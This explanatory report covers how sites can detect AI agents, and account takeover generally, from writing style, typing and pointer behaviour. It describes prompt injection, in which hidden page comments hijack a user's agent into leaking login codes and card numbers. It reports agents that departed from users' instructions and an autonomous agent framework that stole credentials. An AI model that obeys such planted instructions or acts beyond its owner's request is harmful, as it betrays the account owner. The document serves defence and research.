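# Detecting account takeover by AI agents from writing style, typing and pointer movement

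## What account takeover by an AI agent is, and what a detector can ask

Account takeover is the use of an account by someone or something that its owner has not authorised. Typically a thief gets a password, signs in to a bank, mailbox or shop as the customer, and then moves money, reads the mail or orders goods. Most defences apply at sign-in, such as a password, a one-time code or a check that the device is familiar. A session that passes these checks may run for a long time, during which whoever controls it writes messages, types and moves a pointer. Because people differ in how they do these things, a site can store a profile, which is a statistical description of how the owner usually writes, types or points, and compare each new session with it.

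An AI agent is a language model that operates software, usually a web browser, to carry out tasks. A thief can give an agent a stolen password and a goal, so the intruder no longer has to be a person. But owners use agents too, to pay a bill or change a booking, and often give them the account password. A session in which an agent uses the account with the owner's permission is a delegated session. Because of delegated sessions, fraud teams can no longer assume, as they once more or less could, that a machine operating a customer's account means something is wrong.

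### How an agent operates an account

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The model receives an instruction, observes the current state of the page, reasons about the next step and selects an action. Software then executes the action, and the result feeds into the next decision. Paying one bill can take many turns of this loop, since opening the sign-in page, filling in the username and pressing the button may each need a turn.

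Agents differ first in how they read the page. Some, including the computer-use agents from Anthropic and Google, work from screenshots. Others, such as the open-source Browser Use, read the page's code. A few rely on the accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, links and fields that browsers maintain for screen readers. The choice affects what a website can observe. An agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll to find a button below the visible part of the page, whereas an agent that reads the code may have that button in its input from the start.

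Next the model names an action, which usually takes one of two forms, as Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says*. If the model receives text, the surrounding software numbers every element on the page, and the model outputs something like "click [1582]". If it receives a picture, it gives the screen coordinates at which to click or type. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a model that uses only the picture method. The model gets up to three recent screenshots, the conversation so far and the address of the current page, and returns a single action. The browser then updates and the loop starts again. One available action hands control back to the user, who can approve a step or supply missing information, such as a postal address.

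Software called the automation layer turns either form of output into clicks, scrolls and keystrokes in the browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports that the tools in this layer usually wrap either a browser-scripting framework such as Playwright or the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets outside programs control Chrome.

An agent's writing style comes from its model, which composes the words of a message. The automation layer largely determines whether those words reach the page as two hundred separate key presses or as one paste, and whether the pointer travels to a button or simply appears on it. Wang and colleagues found that typing, scrolling and pointer behaviour distinguished the seven agents they tested from people. A developer could presumably change much of that behaviour by rewriting the automation layer, without changing the model.

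Cruder signals often fail because some agents run on the owner's own computer, inside an ordinary browser or a browser extension. Their traffic comes from a home network and carries the same generic browser description as anyone else's. Wang and colleagues note that neither the network address nor that description can be used to distinguish such an agent from a person.

### Four questions and six cases

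Someone looking at a suspicious session might want to know whether the operator is the owner, whether the operator is a machine, whether a machine composed the text, or whether the owner permitted the activity. These questions are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence. Identifying the owner requires a profile of that particular person. Recognising a machine requires examples of machines and people in general, but no individual profile. A detector may be able to study a text's authorship from the text alone, without keyboard data. Permission depends on what the owner wanted, which keystrokes don't directly show.

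Six cases are enough to show how the questions come apart. In the table, "the owner" means the person physically typing and pointing.

| Case | Is this the owner? | Is the operator a machine? | Did a machine compose the text? | Did the owner permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner alone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The owner pasting chatbot text | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The owner's own agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
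| A thief working by hand | No | No | No | No |
| A thief's agent | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The owner's agent, hijacked by a web page | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The text column is the least reliable. Both the owner and a thief working by hand can paste chatbot text, and an owner can dictate the exact words an agent sends. Many sessions contain almost no text, only a few clicks and an amount.

Only the permission column separates the sessions a bank should stop from those it should leave alone. A test for whether the user is the owner flags both thieves, as a bank wants, but it also flags a customer who merely told an agent to check a balance. A test for machines flags that customer's agent too, and misses the thief working by hand. A test for machine-written text flags an owner who had a chatbot polish a letter of complaint.

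The answers for the three agent cases differ only in the last column. A site can often tell a thief's agent from the owner's more reliably than the table suggests, because the thief's agent may be a different product, or it may connect from a new device and send money to a new payee. The two agents are harder to tell apart when both people use the same consumer product. In *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026), Kevin Gosschalk, chief executive of the fraud and bot prevention company Arkose Labs, says that often nothing about the agent itself would reveal that a purchase through Muse, Meta's personal agent, was made with a stolen card. He says the clues are in the account's history, mismatched payment details and the pace of the purchases.

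A hijacked agent is harder still to detect. Suppose an owner asks an agent to compare some hotels, and one page contains a comment, perhaps invisible to people, with instructions addressed to AI agents. The model receives the comment with the rest of the page and has no reliable way to separate it from legitimate content, so its next action may serve whoever wrote the comment. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Iqbal uses an older term, "confused deputy", for an agent that uses its owner's authority on behalf of someone who has none. Iqbal cites cases in which hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments led deployed agents to leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers.

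The first three answers stay the same when the agent is hijacked, because the same agent is still running on the same device under the same login. The same model writes the text and the same automation layer does the clicking, so a detector that compared typing or pointer movement before and after the hijack should find no difference. Asking loosely whether the owner gave permission also produces the wrong answer, since the owner did authorise this agent. The question has to be whether the owner authorised this action, and most of the evidence for that is in the owner's original request, which the website normally never receives. The case still counts as account takeover under the definition at the start of this section, because the person steering the session is a stranger the owner never authorised.

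Iqbal's experiment, which planted attacks in 1,091 captured copies of real web pages, gives some idea of how exposed agents are. Against a conventional planner, in which the model reads the whole page before deciding what to do, 73.1% of the attacks got through. Iqbal's alternative shows the model one page element at a time and limits each action to what that element can do. Against this design, 12.8% got through, and each of those went no further than a request for the user's consent. Because a researcher deliberately placed these attacks, the rates don't measure how often hijacking happens to real customers. They do suggest that this kind of takeover is better stopped inside the agent, before the hijacked agent acts on the website.

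### How to measure a detector's errors

A detector usually gives each session a score and flags sessions that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose a bank scores 200 known takeovers and 10,000 legitimate sessions from 0 to 100 and sets the threshold at 70. The detection rate is the share of takeovers flagged. If 160 of the 200 score above 70, it is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate sessions flagged. If 300 of the 10,000 score above 70, it is 3%. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that flags every session has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

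Lowering the threshold catches more takeovers but also bothers more customers. Studies of typing and pointer movement often summarize this trade-off with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of intruders let in (false acceptances) equals the share of owners turned away (false rejections). If the imaginary bank misses 12 of the 200 takeovers and flags 600 of the 10,000 legitimate sessions at a threshold of 55, its equal error rate is 6%. This measure is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to the threshold a bank would use, since few banks would accept an alarm on roughly one in seventeen legitimate sessions.

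The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures a detector's performance without a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tested whether a browser agent's actions reveal which language model drives it. When the task was to notice a model absent from the training data, most AUCs were above about 0.60. At 0.60, the detector scores an unfamiliar model above a familiar one six times in ten, which is only slightly better than guessing.

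A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If a pasted password turns up in 30% of takeovers and in 3% of the owner's own sessions, the ratio is 10 in favour of takeover. The chance that the account has been taken over also depends on how common takeovers are, so a ratio of 10 does not by itself mean the odds of takeover are ten to one.

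Each of these figures applies only to the question its experiment tested. Kang and colleagues report 100% accuracy for a classifier that distinguished six kinds of agent, human visitors and traditional web crawlers on a site the researchers controlled. The classifier did very well at identifying whether the operator was a machine, and which machine it was. The experiment didn't test whether it could tell an agent working for the account's owner from one working for a thief, because no session involved a stolen account.

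### Agents in accounts in late 2026

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 22 October 2026, brought the subject to wide attention. It reported that major US banks were detecting unauthorised third-party agents inside customer accounts. In most of these cases the customer had given the agent permission and a login, but the bank had not approved it, because most banks require people to sign in to their own accounts. These were therefore delegated sessions, not takeovers in the sense used above. Some banks had also tracked agents that telephoned call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's instructions. An agent that departs from its instructions would belong in the bottom row of the table even though nobody hijacked it.

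Mills relies largely on unnamed sources and gives no counts, so the scale of the problem is unknown. One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to distinguish an agent the customer authorised from one that has gone rogue and got into the account. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, but according to Mills's sources it has begun to block third-party agents. Most banks allow, or are moving towards, read-only access for agents. This reduces the harm from misjudging whose agent it is, because the agent cannot move money.

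Numbers on the spread of consumer agents come mostly from companies that sell protection against bots, so they warrant caution. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Arkose Labs' claim that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions in its customers' traffic from July to September 2026 carried no verified identity. These sessions lacked a cryptographic signature naming the agent product, and Gosschalk concedes that even a signed session does not show whether the user approved the action. By the end of September, 65.2% of Arkose's customers had seen agents on logins, registrations, checkouts and similar pages, but Hinton calculated from the same data that only about one protected session in 5,200 came from a named agent.

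Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and Arkose saw Muse sessions multiply more than thirtyfold within the month. According to DataDome, a competing vendor, agent traffic rose 41.5% over the quarter (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*).

Arkose also classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, against 7.9% of sessions from known bots. Gosschalk acknowledged to Hinton that the gap is partly due to how Arkose defines the two groups. It counts named products as agents and all other automation as bots, so an attack agent that a criminal built at home counts as a bot, which raises the percentage of agent sessions classified as legitimate. Instinct, another personal agent, changes its device characteristics and moves between home and mobile networks much as attackers do. Arkose rated 96.8% of Instinct's sessions medium or high risk but linked none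 of them to an attack. A site that refused every session with such a rating would have turned away nearly all of Instinct's users, because it would have treated signs of automation as evidence that the agent lacked permission.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one case of each, both from Cequence, also a security vendor. At a telecom carrier, automated traffic that appeared the day after a personal agent's launch signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. How quickly it adopted a browser update revealed that it was automated. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic switched almost entirely within about 48 hours, as a centrally managed fleet of browsers would. Cequence judged the traffic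 automated but not malicious, and it continued under monitoring. At an online marketplace, attackers trying out stolen passwords in bulk used the name of a well-known consumer agent for 414,210 visits in one October week. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error.

Evidence about thieves' agents is thinner, and most of it concerns the step before takeover. On 8 September Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who had used a set of cooperating agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026), the attackers first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. There they built the agent framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The framework scanned for credentials, fixed its own faults and rotated its network addresses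 without an operator. Its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

Google added at the time that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines in use against real targets. That caveat may already be out of date. The next edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" and opens by describing attackers' increasing deployment of autonomous multi-agent frameworks. However, an intruder leaves writing, typing and pointer movement to compare with the owner's only when using the account, such as to answer mail or move money, and not when harvesting passwords.

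## Change in an account's writing style

A thief who controls someone's mailbox usually has to write something, such as a request to send the next payment to a different bank account. A detector that compares this message with the owner's earlier mail may find a stylometric shift, which is a measurable change in the account's writing style. Researchers mostly study the problem as authorship verification, which means deciding whether the author of some known texts also wrote a questioned one.

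A change in writing style shows only that the words differ from the account's usual writing, not that someone else has taken over the account. The owner may have pasted in a letter written by a chatbot. A takeover can also leave the style unchanged, for example when a thief resends one of the owner's old emails.

### Topic, genre and mood

Owners also change how they write for ordinary reasons. An accountant who normally emails clients about tax deadlines will use different nouns when she writes to a colleague about a funeral. In a chat app, her sentences get shorter and she drops the greeting. If she is angry, she may be curt. A useful detector therefore has to rely on habits that persist through changes in topic, genre and mood, and it has to compare each message with earlier ones of the same kind.

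Genre is the best measured of the three. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, collected forum posts, reviews and stories by the same people from a German fan-fiction site and described each person's writing in each genre with more than 4,000 features. In their plots, texts grouped mainly by genre, even when one person had written them. But 80% of the features varied less within a person across genres than between people, so much of a person's style does carry over. The figure was 85% between reviews and forum posts, but only 48% between reviews and stories.

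A method that otherwise works can fail if it uses the wrong comparison texts. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Halvani tested a method that checks whether a questioned text is closer to the known author's writing than to other people's. On chat logs, the method was right 92% of the time when the other people's texts were also chat logs, 74% when they were blogs, and 54%, close to guessing, when they were business emails or academic articles.

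There is much less evidence about mood. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026), a study of the short prompts people type to chatbots, states that a person's style shifts with topic, length and cognitive load, though it relies on earlier work for the claim about cognitive load. None of the experiments described below sorted texts by the writer's mood, so nobody has established how many false alarms angry or hurried owners cause.

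### What a style profile contains

Most profiles use four kinds of feature. Function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "which", hold a sentence together and carry little content. Character sequences are strings of letters, spaces and punctuation, usually two to five characters long. Punctuation habits include frequent semicolons or a missing space after a comma. Overall measures include sentence length, the number of paragraphs and the variety of the vocabulary.

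*That Ain't You* (Stringhini and Thonnard, 2014) describes an email detector that uses hundreds of writing habits. They include the use of 344 function words and phrases, with separate entries for "don't" and "do not". The detector also uses 62 character frequencies, 38 formatting habits (such as whether a person numbers a list "1." or "1)") and 33 overall measures.

Function words are useful partly because everyone needs them whatever the topic, and partly because they are hard to control. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, explains that people choose very frequent words without noticing, so these choices are harder to disguise deliberately than vocabulary is. Nini and colleagues propose that a sequence someone uses often enough becomes automatic, and the person then produces it from procedural memory, the memory for habits and skills. For example, one academic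 habitually writes "it is known that" and another "it is well established that", without stopping to choose. As evidence, they cite language loss after brain damage. Damage to the memory for facts can leave fluent, meaningless speech made mostly of function words, while damage to the memory for habits leaves disconnected content words.

Identifying a writer takes a combination of habits. In the Unabomber case, as Mikros recounts, twelve expressions linked the bomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. Many people use "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", which were among the twelve, but the combination was rare.

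However, the argument that function words are hard to control consciously applies only to people. Software can count a victim's function words and reproduce the most common ones, which Stringhini and Thonnard consider easy for an attacker. The next section covers whether a language model can reproduce the whole pattern.

Character sequences capture spelling, word endings and punctuation all at once, which makes them powerful, but they can also mislead a detector. Nini and colleagues give the example of the four characters "f th", which occur in "of the" and "if the", where they reflect grammar, but also in "elf theme" and "grief therapy", where they reflect the topic. If the owner often writes about grief therapy, a detector may accept a stranger who does too.

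One remedy is to mask the content words before measuring style. "Please send the invoice by Friday" might become "Please VERB the NOUN by NOUN". According to Nini and colleagues, an earlier comparison found that masking clearly helped when the texts came from different domains and often hurt when they came from the same one. That makes sense, since an owner's usual topics help identify them as long as those topics stay the same.

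### Burrows's Delta

The best-known measure of stylistic distance is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It is the mean absolute difference between two texts' standardised word frequencies.

The first step is to choose the words, normally the most frequent ones in a reference collection of texts by many people. Burrows used 150, according to *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016), which applies such methods to an anonymous Spanish novel. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the usual range.

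The next step is to standardise the word frequencies, because "the" is so much more common than words like "but" that raw differences in its frequency would outweigh all the others. A word's z-score is its frequency in the text minus its average frequency in the reference collection, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the frequency varies from text to text. For example, if "but" averages 0.50% of all words, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points, an owner who uses it for 0.58% of words has a z-score of 0.8, and a new text with 0.46% has a z-score of −0.4.

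The third step is to take the difference between the two z-scores for each word and ignore its sign. The fourth is to average these differences. With only four words, the calculation might look like this.

| Word | Owner's z-score | New text's z-score | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| the | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| just | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| and | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

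The differences add up to 3.5, and dividing by four gives a Delta of 0.875. It is easy to see that nearly all of this comes from "but", "the" and "just", and very little from "and".

Whether a Delta of 0.875 is large depends on how much the owner's writing normally varies. Literary scholars typically have several candidate authors and pick the one with the smallest Delta, so they only need to know which value is lowest. A mail provider has one candidate, the owner, so it needs a threshold. It could set one by calculating Delta between many pairs of the owner's past texts. If those values usually fall between 0.3 and 0.5, then 0.875 is a clear shift, but if they range from 0.6 to 1.0, it is normal for that owner.

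Nini and colleagues use a method called LambdaG, which scores how much better a new text fits the account owner's writing than other people's. They mask the content words and train a simple statistical model on the owner's sentences to give the probability of each word or punctuation mark after the ones before it. They train 100 more models on random samples of other people's sentences, each as large as the owner's sample. For each word or punctuation mark in the new text, they divide the probability from the owner's model by the probability from each of the other models, take the logarithms and average them. They add up these averages, then use pairs of texts whose authorship is known to convert the total into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. An unusual phrase that the owner also uses therefore counts for more than a common one. In their tests on twelve collections of texts, LambdaG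 did better overall than seven established methods, some of them neural networks.

### Style embeddings

A style embedding uses a neural network to convert a text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that texts by the same author get similar vectors. The network determines which features of the text to use, whereas with Delta a person chooses what to count.

Contrastive learning trains the network on a large collection of texts with known authors, who don't have to include the account's owner. After each batch of texts, the training procedure adjusts the network so that vectors from the same author move closer together and vectors from different authors move apart. After training, the site runs the owner's earlier messages through the network and averages the vectors to get a profile. It then runs each new message through the network and measures how closely its vector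 matches the profile, usually with cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In the table, the owner's four z-scores form one vector and the new text's four form the other. Their products add up to −0.35 and their lengths are about 1.53 and 0.81, so the similarity is about −0.28. The new text therefore departs from the average in a somewhat opposite direction to the owner's writing, which is further evidence that the owner did not write it.

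Cosine Delta, an established variant, applies the cosine to z-scores. Mikros cites research suggesting that it works because writers differ more in the overall pattern of their departures from the norm than in the size of each departure. Newer variants have brought no dramatic gain. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, tested two on literary texts in four languages. One was about as accurate as Cosine Delta, and the other matched or beat Burrows's original Delta.

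It is hard to know whether a learned embedding captures style or subject matter. If each author in the training data writes about one subject, the network can tell authors apart by subject alone. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) reviews several attempts to prevent this. One group trained its network to separate different people in the same conversation, who are presumably discussing the same thing. Another had a language model write near-identical paraphrases that differ in one of 40 known style features. It remains unclear whether style and content can be fully separated. The paper cites a study in which many supposedly topic-neutral features varied with topic.

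In their own tests, accuracy also varied widely with the material. An embedding called STAR picked the right author for 76% of texts in a collection of fan fiction, but for only 18% in a collection of corporate emails. Genre isn't the only difference between the collections, since the email set also has stray error messages and uneven lists of candidate authors. Still, corporate email is closer than fan fiction to what a thief writes from a stolen account.

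The more sophisticated method does not always perform best, either. In Kiefer and colleagues' main experiment, a large language model they had trained for verification outperformed both an embedding and a classifier using hand-picked features. When they cut every text to 500 words and reduced the training sets to equal size, the embedding did best on reviews and stories and the classifier did best on forum posts, though the language model was close behind.

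### Short messages and changing topics

Every method is less accurate on short texts, as Delta illustrates. In the example above, "but" averages 0.50% of words, with a standard deviation of 0.10 percentage points. A 100-word email usually contains "but" once or not at all. The z-score is −5 if the word is absent (0%) and +5 if it appears once (1%). A single "but" therefore moves the score by ten standard deviations, even though it is almost no evidence of who wrote the email.

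Stringhini and Thonnard cite earlier research which found that at least about 250 words are needed to identify an author reliably. In a public archive of email from executives at Enron, the collapsed energy company, 78% of the messages they checked were shorter than that, and half had fewer than 100 words. A detector can pool several messages to reach the minimum, but that doesn't help if the thief needs to send only one.

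Patel and colleagues used even shorter texts, taking 20 prompts from each of 1,034 chatbot users. The median prompt was 98 characters long, or roughly 15 to 20 words. Their best verification method, which compared word frequencies by cosine similarity, had an equal error rate of 38.1%, so it rejected nearly four in ten genuine users.

That figure is probably too pessimistic for account protection. The experiment compared each stranger with every stored profile and kept the best match, whereas a thief has to match one particular owner. It also identified users by internet address, so some may have been several people. However, word frequencies reflect topic as well as style, so someone who always asks about the same programming library is easy to recognise only until they ask about something else.

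A general-purpose embedding did worse, with an equal error rate of about 46%. Its makers trained it to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, which is useful for search but removes the differences in wording that identify a writer. A site therefore can't rely on just any text embedding to measure style.

A change of genre lowers accuracy even when there is plenty of text. Kiefer and colleagues' language model had an F1 score of 0.89 on pairs of reviews after training on reviews, and about 0.2 less after training on stories or forum posts. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of same-author pairs that a method finds with the share of its same-author verdicts that are correct.) Training on a mixture of genres recovered part of the loss.

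### Early detectors of compromised accounts

The first large systems for detecting stolen accounts from their messages made little use of writing style. *COMPA* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2013) built profiles of Twitter and Facebook users from seven features of each message: the hour, the application that sent it, the language, the topic, the linked websites, the people it addressed and whether those people were nearby. Only the language feature depended on the wording itself, and it only identified which language the message was in, such as English or Spanish. On Twitter, the sending application carried by far the most weight.

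COMPA grouped similar messages sent in the same hour, then flagged the whole group if enough of them broke their senders' profiles. One unusual message was therefore not enough to flag an account. The threshold was about 77% for a group of ten and 10% for groups of around 145 or more, because so many similar messages are already suspicious.

COMPA grouped messages with similar text and flagged 343,229 accounts from 1.4 billion tweets collected between May and August 2011. Egele and colleagues judged 12,382 (3.6%) of the flagged accounts to be mistakes, though this share is not the false-alarm rate. A separate check gives a closer estimate of that rate. They built profiles for 64,368 randomly chosen users and found that about 4% of the latest messages broke the sender's profile, with no malicious activity among those they inspected. On a network with millions of messages a day, profiles alone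 would have raised too many false alarms to be useful, so COMPA needed the grouping to be workable.

Egele and colleagues acknowledge that COMPA can't catch an intruder who posts a single message from a single account. An AI agent that words every message differently might also escape COMPA's grouping of similar messages. Their 2015 paper, *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks*, extended the approach to individual high-profile accounts, such as those of news organisations, where one false message can do great damage.

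Stringhini and Thonnard's email detector, IdentityMailer, did judge single messages. It used the writing habits listed above, along with how and when the user composes mail (such as the hour and whether replies include the original message) and whom the user writes to. For each user, a classifier learned to separate that person's sent mail from a sample of other people's. If a new email didn't fit the user's usual patterns, the system would hold it and send a confirmation code to the user's phone.

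The test used 126,075 emails from 148 Enron users and treated other people's legitimate emails as forgeries. For users with at least 1,000 sent emails, the system blocked about 90% of forgeries and demanded confirmation for one genuine email in 12. For those with at least 8,000, it blocked 96% and demanded confirmation for one in 58. At 33 emails a day, the average the paper cites for office workers, that is nearly three interruptions a day with 1,000 sent emails and about one every two days with 8,000. The system also detected about 90% of real attack emails, relabelled as if each user had sent them, after 1,000 sent emails.

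When IdentityMailer used only writing habits, its false alarm rate for users with 1,000 sent emails rose from about 8% to 22%, or about seven interruptions a day. For users with 8,000 sent emails, the rate was still 9.8%. Much of the system's success came from data on whom people write to and when.

IdentityMailer also faced an early form of the delegated session. Executives sometimes let assistants write emails for them, and the system would flag these because the owner hadn't written them. Stringhini and Thonnard suggested storing a profile for each person allowed to use the account. Storing a profile for the owner's AI agent might work too, but a thief using the same agent would then also match it.

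### Forged changes to software

The most thorough recent test concerns programmers' commits to shared code repositories. A commit is a set of added and deleted lines, with a short message explaining them. An attacker who steals a trusted developer's account can commit malicious code under that developer's name. In *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, Ravich and Fire (2026) tried to recognise such commits by their style.

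They took 398,505 commits by 4,474 Linux kernel developers, dating from April 2005 to June 2026. They merged records in which one person appeared under several names or addresses, removed sign-offs, email addresses and links from the messages, and replaced numbers in the code with placeholders. They then trained a style embedding, which takes the message and the code together, on commits from 3,131 developers and tested it on a separate group of 672. They could fill each training batch from a single part of the kernel, so that the network couldn't distinguish developers only by what they work on.

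The first test used 13,440 pairs of commits, and in half of the pairs the same person wrote both commits. The AUC was 0.93. An embedding of the commit message alone also reached 0.93, and an embedding of the code alone reached 0.91. A simpler method that counted short character sequences reached 0.83.

To detect takeovers, Ravich and Fire added a second stage that compares each new commit with the previous 20 under the same name and averages the distances. They tested it by putting wrong names on 10% of the commits. With the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine commits, the combined embedding caught 73.7% of the misattributed ones and the message-only version caught 77.2%. They call this the easiest case because the actual writer isn't trying to imitate the named developer. A randomly chosen developer may also work on a different part of the kernel, in which case the difference in topic helps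 the detector.

Commit messages were most useful for short commits, because a few lines of code contain little style. Ravich and Fire therefore made the detector score a commit by its message if the code change is under 1,000 characters, by its code if the change is 6,000 characters or more, and by an equal mix of the two in between. They then applied the detector to two real compromises without retraining the embeddings.

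In March 2021, attackers added two commits to the code of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. They used the names of two leading developers, Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov, and disguised the changes as typo fixes. The commits contained a backdoor that would have let outsiders run their own code on affected websites. PHP's maintainers caught it before any release. Ravich and Fire ranked 26,680 commits by 29 members of the project from most to least suspicious. A reviewer working down the list would have read 248 innocent commits before the first forgery and 274 before the second, about 1% of the list. Ranking by code alone would have put 11,700 innocent commits ahead of the first forgery.

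The second case, ForceMemo, was a 2026 campaign against hundreds of Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The attackers used stolen credentials to rewrite existing commits. They kept the victim's name and the original date, but replaced the code with a malicious version and the message with a bland one such as "Update README.md". Ravich and Fire ranked the commits within each project. In the typical project, a reviewer working down the list would have looked at one innocent commit before reaching the forgery, and the median share of the list reviewed was 0.8%. In the worst case, the reviewer would have looked at 126 innocent commits out of 300, or 42%.

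These figures cover 28 of the 62 forgeries in the 40 projects that Ravich and Fire examined. The detector couldn't score the other 34 because the victims had too few earlier commits available, even after the researchers shortened the comparison from 20 commits to five. Four of the 28 projects needed far more review than the rest. The victims in those four had erratic histories, full of bulk uploads and large repetitive edits, so a malicious bulk change looked fairly normal.

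Both rankings were retrospective. The PHP result covers only two forgeries, so it is closer to an anecdote than a detection rate, as Ravich and Fire acknowledge. They recommend using such scores to decide which commits a person should check first, and they advise against automatic blocking.

The study did not test an intruder who imitates the developer or changes style gradually. This matters because commit messages, the most informative part of short commits, are public and easy to copy. Code is probably harder to imitate, since it also has to work, but the study did not test that either.

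Neither case involved an intruder known to be an AI agent. The PHP attack happened 20 months before ChatGPT's release, and Ravich and Fire give no evidence that an agent wrote the ForceMemo code. They also did not try to find or remove commits that developers had written with AI help, so they don't know how such commits affected the profiles. A developer who starts handing routine work to a coding agent could look like an impostor on the first day. Once the last 20 commits under that developer's name are all the agent's, an intruder's agent running on the same model might look like the account's owner.

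## Text written by a language model: imitation by an intruder and help for the owner

An intruder can tell a language model to copy the owner's style so that an email sounds as if the owner wrote it. The owner may also have a chatbot write an email, which may then sound unlike the owner even though nobody has broken into the account.

### Two tests that can disagree

Authorship verification tests whether a text fits the owner's earlier writing. AI-text detection tests only whether a machine wrote it.

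Some AI-written texts pass authorship verification but fail AI-text detection. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had six language models write emails in the style of individual Enron employees. Their verification models accepted about 96% of these emails as the employee's own work, but GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, classified only 17% of GPT-4o's emails as human. GPT-4o's news articles passed verification 95% of the time, but GPTZero classified fewer than one in a thousand as human.

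A thief who types a message in his own words produces the opposite result. GPTZero classified 99.2% of the genuine Enron emails as human, so it would almost never have flagged a message that one employee wrote from another's account. The verification models would usually have caught it, since they were right about 89% of the time on genuine emails.

A letter written by a chatbot is likely to fail both tests whether the owner or a thief used the chatbot, so running both still does not reliably tell the two apart.

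### How well models imitate one person

People impersonated each other in writing long before chatbots. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a cruise and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

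One might expect a language model to do better, because it can take in hundreds of emails at once. A thief who controls a mailbox can also give it plenty of samples from the owner's sent mail.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models in December 2025 and January 2026. They used Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each and represented style with an embedding. They compared reviews by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity), where smaller means a closer match. Among 2,144 reviewers, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. A threshold of 0.2648 best separated the two kinds of pair, so they counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the owner's reviews was below that threshold.

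They then picked the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style. Each model received three reviews by one of these people and had to write another about a different kind of product. They used two prompts, a simple instruction to learn the person's style and a longer one with a list of aspects of style to attend to and a ban on copying sentences. Each model wrote 400 reviews, half with each prompt.

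| Model | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, copying forbidden | Sentences copied exactly, simple prompt | Sentences copied exactly, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |

Across both prompts, Gemini passed 32.5% of the time and the other models between 0 and 2.5%. But Gemini's success came largely from copying. With the simple prompt, it copied nearly four whole sentences per review from the owner's texts, and telling it not to copy made little difference. In one review, it copied almost word for word a customer's complaint about buying a Proctor-Silex, replacing the brand name with an insult.

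People repeat their own sentences too. When Gupta and Ishihara compared half of each person's reviews with the other half, they found 58 identical sentences across the 100 reviewers. Gemini copied far more than that, and every other model copied fewer. A site that stores the owner's old messages could search new ones for copied sentences, so copying may be easier to catch than imitation by a model that has learned the owner's style. The search would have to allow for sign-offs and standard replies, which owners often reuse.

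The 100 chosen reviewers wrote more consistently than most people do, which probably made them easier to imitate. The more alike a person's own reviews were, the closer the imitations came, with a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. How unusual the person's style was made no reliable difference.

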